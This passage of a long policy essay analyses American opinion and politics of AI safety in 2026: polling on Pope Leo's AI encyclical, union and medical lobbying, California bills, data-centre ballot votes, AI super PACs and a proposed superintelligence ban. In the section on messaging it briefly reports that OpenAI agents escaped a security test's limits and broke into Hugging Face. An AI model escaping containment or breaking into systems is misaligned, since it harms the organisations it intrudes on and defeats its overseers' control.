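| If anyone builds artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die | Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher | 22% |

People who liked the pope and people who disliked him agreed with his statements at similar rates. YouGov suggests that his ideas about AI are less polarising than other aspects of his papacy. That is plausible, but the poll cannot show whether people would still agree if they knew the ideas were his, and his opponents might not. Most people also agreed with the optimistic statements from two company leaders, which suggests that most people will agree with a mild, general statement about AI whoever wrote it.

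Only the last statement is about catastrophe, and half of Americans disagreed with it. It is much stronger than the usual warning about loss of control because it presents the outcome as certain. The 22% therefore measures support for one sweeping prediction, and many of the people who rejected it may still worry about losing control of AI.

Surveys show that Americans held views like Leo's before he published his encyclical. The Weirton Daily Times (2026) compared the encyclical with a survey that Elon University ran the previous September. More than half of the 1,005 adults surveyed expected AI to do more harm than good to core human capacities, such as empathy and deep thinking. A March survey by ACS Technologies (2026), a company that sells software to churches, reported separately on Catholics, who were about 315 of its 1,500 respondents. They were willing to use AI as a tool in ministry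 but not as a substitute for human contact, which the company presented as close to the pope's view. If a pollster finds the same opinions among Catholics next year, that will not be evidence that the encyclical created them.

### The missing survey

No published survey appears to have measured how many Catholics have heard of *Magnifica Humanitas*, and no published experiment appears to have shown its message to a random group of people. The missing survey is the more basic gap. Pollsters asked Catholics about *Laudato Si'* within weeks of its release and found that most had not heard of it. Awareness of the new encyclical can't be universal, because 9% of American Catholics told Pew in June that they had never heard of Pope Leo.

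YouGov could have estimated the effect of Leo's endorsement by naming him to a random half of its 1,604 respondents. The estimate would have been rough. With about 800 people in each half, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of 7 points or more, while the average effect in the pooled experiments was about 1 point.

A larger panel would be the best way to study the real event. People's answers about AI are less stable than answers on long-settled subjects. Annenberg's test-retest correlations, which measure how closely each person's second answer matched the first, were 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for data centres. At a correlation of 0.6, a panel would need

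n = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) × (2.8 ÷ 0.01)² = 15,680 people

to detect a 1-point change, twice as many as at 0.8. Pew's national panel had 1,848 Catholics in June 2026. With the weighting Pew uses, it could probably detect a change of about 4 points among them, provided it had asked the same question beforehand.

### The pope's standing among Republicans

A pope's endorsement may carry less weight with people who have come to dislike him. In a Pew survey that began the day after the encyclical's release, 78% of American Catholics viewed Leo favourably, down from 84% in August 2025 (Smith 2026, *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably*).

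| Catholics | Favourable, Aug 2025 | Favourable, Jun 2026 | Unfavourable, Aug 2025 | Unfavourable, Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican or lean Republican | 84% | 72% | 6% | 22% |
| Democratic or lean Democratic | 89% | 84% | 2% | 5% |

The 12-point fall among Republicans is too large to be chance. About 830 Republicans took part in 2026, and if the earlier survey had a similar number, the standard error of the change is about 3 points. Their unfavourable views rose by 16 points, because some who previously had no opinion of Leo now had a bad one.

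The encyclical is an unlikely cause of the fall. Leo and Trump had quarrelled publicly in April over the war in Iran. Leo blamed war on leaders with a "delusion of omnipotence", and Trump called him weak on crime and terrible for foreign policy. In a poll that month reported by YouGov (2026), Republicans sided with Trump and his vice-president, JD Vance, over Leo on the war by 66% to 10%, while Catholics of all parties sided with Leo by 42% to 31%. By the end of May, 39% of Catholic Republicans thought Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration, but 32% thought Trump had been too critical of Leo. Pew's question was about the pope in general, and most respondents could have read only a few headlines about the encyclical when they answered. There was no survey between August and May, so it is unclear when the fall happened, but the quarrel gave Republicans a far more obvious reason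 for it than the encyclical did.

Leo was less popular among Catholic Republicans than Francis was at a similar stage. PRRI's *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics* reports that 67% of Catholic Republicans and 79% of Catholic Democrats viewed Leo favourably. In 2015, 90% of Catholic Republicans viewed Francis favourably, so the Republicans who attacked *Laudato Si'* that year were contradicting a pope whom their own Catholic voters liked.

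Disapproval of Leo over Iran may or may not spread to his views on AI. Most Catholic Republicans still like him, and Republicans and Democrats among the public are closer on AI than on the war. The pope can also win support outside his Church when people like the cause. In a poll reported by ABC News (2026), 66% of Americans and 70% of Catholics reacted positively to his April request that Americans contact Congress to work for peace. He was asking citizens to do something specific, whereas the bishops' lobbyists have been taking his AI message to politicians themselves.

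### Citing the pope and changing a law

Granado said that policymakers seemed to have taken Leo's call into account and that everyone he talked to was excited about the pope. Adkins reported that legislative staff in Minnesota had asked for a study group on the encyclical. Both men work for the bishops, so they have an interest in believing that politicians are listening. The National Catholic Register's report quoted no lawmaker who had changed a bill or a vote because of the encyclical.

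A politician who quotes the pope in support of a law may have wanted that law already. To show influence, a researcher would need evidence that something changed because of the encyclical, such as a new clause taken from the bishops' proposals or a senator who switched sides and gave the encyclical as the reason. The federal bills the bishops' officials discussed do not yet provide such evidence. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would make platforms add safety features for minors and which the bishops call a good start, had been stalled in the Senate since 2025. It had 76 co-sponsors, well above the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, so winning over another senator would add little. The obstacle must be something else, perhaps which bills the leaders of each house choose to bring to a vote. In November 2025, half a year before the encyclical, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced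 their bill to make employers report jobs lost to AI.

Minnesota is a clearer case. The state enacted a law requiring parents' consent before a child under 16 can open a social media account, but legislators failed to pass a ban on recreational chatbots for minors. The Minnesota Catholic Conference had supported the law, and the state's bishops had supported the ban. The state constitution required the 2026 regular session to end by 18 May, a week before Leo's letter appeared, so legislators had almost certainly decided both bills without it. The Conference's own lobbying may have influenced the outcomes, but one success and one failure are too little evidence to tell.

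Granado also saw a turning point in Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which asks companies to give the government access to models that could be a security risk. Of the measures the Catholic officials discussed, this order is the most closely related to AI safety. Granado described an internal White House debate and encouraged the administration to listen to religious groups, but he did not claim that the encyclical had produced the order.

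### What unions and doctors obtained

A union's influence is easier to trace in a contract, because the union signs it. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023. Under its new contract with the Hollywood studios, AI could not count as a writer, and studios could not make writers use it and had to disclose any AI-generated material they gave a writer. The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days that year and won rules requiring consent and payment when a studio makes a digital replica of a performer. The studios had resisted many of these terms before the strikes, so the unions almost certainly caused the change. As with the dockworkers' agreement on containers, the unions did not have to persuade the public first.

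Laws involve many more people, and a union's support is only one influence on them. Union-backed bills in California have had very different outcomes. In each case below, the legislature passed the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, decided whether it became law.

| California bill | Institution supporting it | Main concern | Governor's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver in heavy self-driving trucks, 2023 and again in 2024 | Teamsters union | Jobs, road safety | Vetoed both times |
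| Limits on contracts for digital replicas of performers, 2024 | SAG-AFTRA | Jobs, control of one's likeness | Signed |
| Doctors, and not AI alone, to decide when insurers refuse care as unnecessary, 2024 | California Medical Association | Patients | Signed |
| Safety tests and a shutdown capability for the largest AI models, 2024 | SAG-AFTRA, among many others | Catastrophic harm | Vetoed |
| Human oversight of automated firing and discipline, 2025 | California Labor Federation | Jobs, fairness | Vetoed |

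Newsom signed the two bills that each applied a narrow rule to one industry, and vetoed those that would have constrained a new industry's main product or employers throughout the economy. The studios had already agreed to consent rules for replicas in their contract with the actors, so the law required little more of them. The medical association could rely on a principle that legislators already accepted, that doctors should make medical decisions. But these are a handful of bills from one state under one governor, chosen because a union or professional body backed them, and a fuller list could show a different pattern.

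The 2024 bill on large models was the one that dealt with loss of control, because it would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. The actors' union supported it although it had little to do with acting. Technology companies and several prominent Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Newsom objected that it singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. The following year he signed a lighter law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Unions were not the main authors of either measure, so the actors' union could publicly support the cause but could not threaten to strike if the governor refused.

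## Can concern about AI safety win and keep a broad constituency?

Most Americans agree with the main demands of AI safety campaigners, but hardly any choose a candidate on that basis. Churches, unions and professional bodies could help turn that agreement into votes, or they could tie the cause to one party and lose half its supporters.

### Opinion in late 2026

In October 2026, 64% of American adults told the AP-NORC Center that AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and about half said the same about promoting innovation (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

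Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reports that 86% of Americans would make AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% would not. It also found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 52% were more worried about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% were more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

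Democrats and Republicans barely differ on how risky they think AI is. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party handled AI better than the other, though 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of it.

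Other countries look similar. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person chose between pairs of imaginary regulations whose features varied at random, including whether the aim was safety or innovation. They picked proposals aimed at safety about 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44%. The preference was weakest in China, where it could be due to chance. Left-right ideology did not affect support for regulation.

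That last result may not hold everywhere. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a German survey from June 2023 and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought existing policy was adequate. The two studies used different questions and methods, so it is unclear whether German opinion changed or was always more divided than the seven-country average suggests.

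### Agreeing and voting

A constituency is a lasting body of voters or organisations that politicians expect to reward or punish them on an issue. A majority in a poll may be nothing of the kind. Suppose that voters divide 86% to 9% on safety standards, as in the Quinnipiac poll, and that one supporter in 100 would change their vote over the issue. A candidate who backs the standards gains

0.86 × 0.01 = 0.0086, or 0.9 points.

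If one opponent in ten would change their vote, perhaps because their job or savings depend on AI companies, the candidate loses

0.09 × 0.10 = 0.009, or 0.9 points.

The candidate gets nothing for taking a position that voters favour by more than nine to one.

Voters give AI very little weight. In a New York Times/Siena poll described in *Washington Letter* (Scanlon, 2026), 61% of voters opposed building data centres for AI, but fewer than 1% named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. In November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's top issue and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

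The 1% figure probably understates AI's influence on votes. The interviews took place before warnings from AI executives changed the news that month, and a voter who blames a data centre for a higher electricity bill may well answer "the economy". Even so, 1% is far below the 73% who worry about human survival.

People act much less than they say they will. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Almost 43% said they would sign a petition about automation and AI, but when given a link to the real petition, about 3% of the sample signed. Signing takes a minute, and voting against one's usual party is a much bigger step.

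### What raises concern and what lowers it

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent, came last in every demographic group. The researchers attribute this to people avoiding reminders of death, underestimating exponential growth, and engaging poorly with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Their search data fit the last explanation, since searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025.

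Trippenbach and colleagues work for groups that want to mobilise the public, so they had no motive to find mobilisation hopeless. But their ranking of themes went against what many safety campaigners had been doing. Also, a message about jobs may mobilise people only for laws about jobs.

Their argument allows for warnings of catastrophe that come with a real example. They say *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, succeeded because viewers already knew what had happened to Hiroshima. AI had no such precedent when they wrote, but there was a small one in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

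That summer the consultancy Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how far they agreed. The first script justified fear of catastrophe by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. It persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of the break-in. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the new script had a sizable persuasive effect on both conservatives and liberals. Most participants had not heard of the incident.

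This evidence is only suggestive. The groups were small, the summary gives no scores, and the second script also differed in other ways, such as acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction and dropping an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber. Nationally, the incident had little visible effect on general expectations, perhaps partly because some people had not heard of it. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

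A longer argument can change the views of people who choose to listen to it. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard and answered objections from the moderator, Greg Kestin. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

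| How much they had heard of the argument before | People | Average change in estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | −4 |

The audience chose to attend a talk on extinction, and the comparison leaves out half of them. The study had no control group, the second survey came straight after the talk, and the speaker helped write the study. The useful result is the difference between newcomers and the well informed. Most Americans are newcomers, but few will spend an hour on the subject.

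Battiston and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on framing because they randomly assigned people to read political statements about automation and AI. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Optimistic and balanced statements also made people about 3 points less willing to sign any petition. The researchers conclude that politicising AI changes policy preferences but reduces mobilisation, which may be why parties had avoided the subject.

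None of these studies randomly attached a party, church or union to a message about AI safety. Engagious changed the messenger only by replacing executives with an incident between rounds. Battiston and colleagues presented their statements as the words of an unnamed politician. Researchers can still only infer from work on other issues how voters react when they hear that "Democrats" or "the pope" want a limit on AI.

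### Statements and party loyalty

Eight in ten Americans already want human control, so a bishops' letter or union resolution in favour of it can persuade few more people. Such statements could do more for a measure that people know little about. Engagious found conservatives wary of "more regulation" but receptive to particular steps, such as requiring companies to report dangerous incidents or to be able to switch a system off. If a church endorsed one of those steps and its clergy repeated the endorsement, conservative members might be reassured that the step was moderate. The average effect would still be small if it was close to the 1 point in the pooled experiments on religious messages. The church would lose people if it endorsed regulation in general, because listeners who distrust the government would imagine the details for themselves.

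Party loyalty could do much more damage. Catholic Republicans mostly kept their views on climate change in 2015 because their party had already taken a side, and opinion on stem cells split further along party lines after John Kerry campaigned on the issue. The parties are still forming their positions on AI. Trump has resisted calls to slow development because he fears China would gain an advantage. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes how Democrats in Texas made data centres a campaign issue in 2026. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, called for an end to the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship, asked for a moratorium.

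Two-thirds of the public dislike how Trump handles AI, so it is tempting for Democrats to make safety their own cause. That may win them votes, but Republicans may then start to discount the issue. AI safety would gain supporters if well-known Republicans backed limits for conservative reasons. Some conservatives already have such reasons. Conservatives in the Engagious groups worried more than liberals about China obtaining advanced chips, and most of the conservative men who feared that China would ignore American rules wanted a binding international agreement.

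### Jobs, experts and lawmakers

Unions are best placed to reach people repeatedly, and job loss is the AI risk that mobilises people most readily. A union could add to the constituency for AI safety by persuading members that the systems threatening their jobs also need outside testing and a means of shutdown. The car workers' change of mind on the Korean trade agreement suggests that members may follow quickly on a question about their own industry. But a union can also settle, as West Coast dockworkers did when they accepted containers in return for pensions and job guarantees. A union that wins similar terms on AI has less reason to keep fighting for anything else. Building unions may go further and oppose limits, because data centres give their members work, as nuclear plants did.

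Professional bodies face a different difficulty, which is that AI experts disagree about the chance of catastrophe. A consensus message works best when it corrects a large misperception, as the Czech doctors' survey did on vaccines. If computer scientists' societies argued in public about the chance of catastrophe, voters would be as poorly guided as the British were on GM crops in May 1999. The societies might do better to survey their members on a narrower question, such as whether outsiders should test the most powerful models before release. If a large majority said yes and the public had guessed a much smaller share, the result could win supporters. Company leaders are poor substitutes for the societies, since 74% of Americans have little or no trust in those leaders.

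Direct access to lawmakers does not depend on public attention, which suits an issue that few people vote on. It works when officials need something the institution has, such as doctors' authority on a rule about refusing care. An institution that wanted tests for AI models would have to offer comparable expertise or political cover, and AI companies have more of the expertise. AI safety would lose supporters if this access looked like a bargain with one party, a risk Grzymała-Busse identifies for churches. A new government can also end the access and repeal the rules it produced, since few voters would notice the loss of a rule they never knew about.

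### Popular votes and campaign money

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures restricting data centres (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), and data centres lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities.

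*Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists voters' concerns as energy bills, land use, local control and the economic effects of AI, so these votes do not measure fear of uncontrolled AI. Measures also tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. The results do show that people will vote for a restriction when the technology burdens their own town and the restriction has no downside for them.

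A statewide measure on powerful AI models would be a harder test, because companies would have a reason to spend heavily against it. Support for GM labels in California fell by about 12 points during the opponents' expensive advertising campaign. A safety measure that started at 86% could fall twice as far and still pass. It would probably start lower, though, because voters would be judging a specific text with specific drawbacks. Its chances would be better if it set a simple rule with a visible benefit and avoided any clause that opponents could present as a tax or a loss of useful services.

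The AI industry has already put money into elections through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
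| Aim | Light regulation, with one national rulebook overriding state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | The AI company Anthropic |
| Spending on Alex Bores, New York | More than $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |

Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, finished second in a June Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. The network that wanted stronger rules spent nearly twice as much as its rival and lost, but the winner shared much of its position, so the result is weak evidence of what voters think of AI safety. Before the general election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million the networks spent on primaries went to this race.

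Both networks then became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in the autumn was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans supported by either network in the closest races also lost.

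The AI issue does not explain all of these defeats. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger over data centres helped, but Republicans would have lost many close races in such a year anyway. Win rates are also a poor guide. The cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

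*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future funded one advertisement praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior" and another praising a Utah Democrat for fighting MAGA. Public First's groups also praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Evidently neither side thought AI was the subject most likely to win a race, and a campaign that never mentions AI cannot persuade voters to care about it.

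### A ban that people agree on until someone writes it

The Statement on Superintelligence shows how broad a coalition can be when its members need only agree on one sentence. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published it in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, the Democratic former official Susan Rice and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

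The statement's signatories did not have to agree on how to recognise superintelligence before it exists, who would certify the consensus, or whether today's models already count as steps towards it. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, had to answer such questions when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

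Each added demand gives some supporters a reason to leave. A conservative who signed the statement may oppose a new federal department, and someone who fears only superintelligence may object to a pause on useful models. Reason magazine made the second objection in the title of a November 2026 article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. That month Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

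The public is divided over scope too. When Quinnipiac asked adults what American companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated and 47% chose to slow down. So 77% want companies to stop or slow down, but neither option has a majority. Opinion on human cloning was divided in the same way in 2001.

Cloning legislation failed because each camp preferred no law to the other camp's version. AI safety campaigners have less reason to reject a narrower law, because people who want to stop all advanced AI development can support a ban on only self-improving systems without giving up their principles. The coalition could therefore grow by accepting the narrow ban as a first step. It would split if the ban also cancelled stricter state laws, as Leading the Future wants a national rulebook to do, because supporters of strong limits could then reasonably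 prefer no federal law.

### How AI differs from the four earlier technologies

Few people ever used a cloned embryo or a stem cell treatment, but many use AI every day. Familiarity helped to make IVF acceptable, and it could do the same for AI. It also exposes people to AI's faults. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 53% said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Still, using AI seems to make people see it as a danger to others more than to themselves, since 49% called it very or extremely risky for society and 24% said the same about the risk to themselves.

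Unlike embryo research, which threatened nobody's wages, AI gives both unions and non-union workers a direct interest in the law. Lundgren and Tallberg found no difference between occupations in support for regulation, so worry about jobs extends well beyond the workers most exposed. AI incidents are also more visible. Congress could wait to act on cloning because no scientist had cloned a child, but an AI company has already had to explain a break-in by its own agents.

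Institutions move slowly compared with AI. After President Bush's 2001 decision on stem cell research, the American bishops took nearly seven years to publish a document devoted to the subject. In 2026, the news about AI changed between the interviews for the New York Times/Siena poll and its publication.

The Catholic Church has a settled doctrine on embryos, but no church has one on superintelligence. Religious leaders are therefore free to compromise over where a law should draw its lines, but they also have less doctrine to appeal to. Only 24% of Americans in the survey by Eom and colleagues agreed that creating AI is a matter of right and wrong, and 27% said it was wrong to create it whatever the benefits. The equivalent figure for GM food was 45%, the share who would prohibit it whatever its risks and benefits.

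### The case for optimism

The best argument for optimism is that people can support AI safety laws without agreeing on whether AI could cause human extinction. Participants in the Engagious groups backed all six policies they heard about, including federal testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. A parent worried about chatbots, a truck driver worried about his job and a researcher worried about loss of control could all want outside tests of AI systems. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research worked similarly, because MPs could accept it without settling what an embryo is.

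Time may also favour the cause. Every serious incident makes the warnings more plausible, and a fund of about $100 million did not make the campaign for light rules popular. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Republicans and Democrats among the public still agree on the issue, whereas they were divided over climate change in 2015.

### The case for pessimism

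Broad agreement about the risk from AI has not produced a constituency. In a July 2023 poll cited by Kestin and Soares, 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. More than three years later, fewer than 1% would base their vote on AI.

The more immediate concerns that bring people in can also be met one at a time, without limiting the most powerful models. A town can block a data centre, a union can win a contract, and parents can get a law on children's chatbots. Each group then has less reason to stay in the coalition, which leaves the people who fear losing control of AI to press alone for the demand that costs companies most. This has partly happened in California, where the governor signed narrow rules for actors and patients but vetoed the 2024 AI safety bill.

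Pessimists describe the present more accurately, but their case depends on AI staying a minor concern for voters. A wave of job losses or an incident that killed people could change that within weeks. Such a shock would probably raise concern before people agreed on what the law should say, so a coalition that had already agreed on a narrow draft law would be best placed to act on that concern.

### Predictions

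The table gives seven predictions with rough probabilities. These are judgements, except for the forecast about the pope's endorsement, which comes from the pooled experiments. Endorsements in those experiments had an average effect of 1 point, with a standard deviation of 2.8. A study with 1,000 people in each group adds a sampling error of 2.2 points, which raises the standard deviation to √(2.8² + 2.2²) = 3.6. About 82% of results would therefore fall between −5 and +5 points.

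| Prediction | Wrong if | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Support for human control of AI stays high through 2028 | An AP-NORC poll finds fewer than 70% calling it extremely or very important | 85% |
| AI remains a minor voting issue in 2028 | 5% or more name AI or data centres as their top issue in the last national New York Times/Siena poll before the election | 65% |
| The parties' supporters move apart by the end of 2028 | No national survey of 2,000 or more adults finds a gap of 10 points in the share who call AI very or extremely risky for society | 60% |
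| Naming Pope Leo as a supporter of an AI safety policy changes average support by less than 5 points | The first randomised experiment with at least 1,000 people in each group finds a larger change | 80% |
| Congress does not ban superintelligence before January 2029 | A federal ban becomes law | 90% |
| Local limits on data centres keep winning in November 2028 | Fewer than 80% of such measures pass | 75% |
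| Any statewide measure limiting powerful AI models loses at least 10 points of support if opponents spend $20 million or more | Support falls by less between the first public poll and the vote | 75% |

If more than 5% of voters come to name AI as a top issue, the most likely reason will be heavy job losses that they blame on it. If that happened while Republicans and Democrats still saw the danger similarly, AI safety would have the broad constituency it now lacks.
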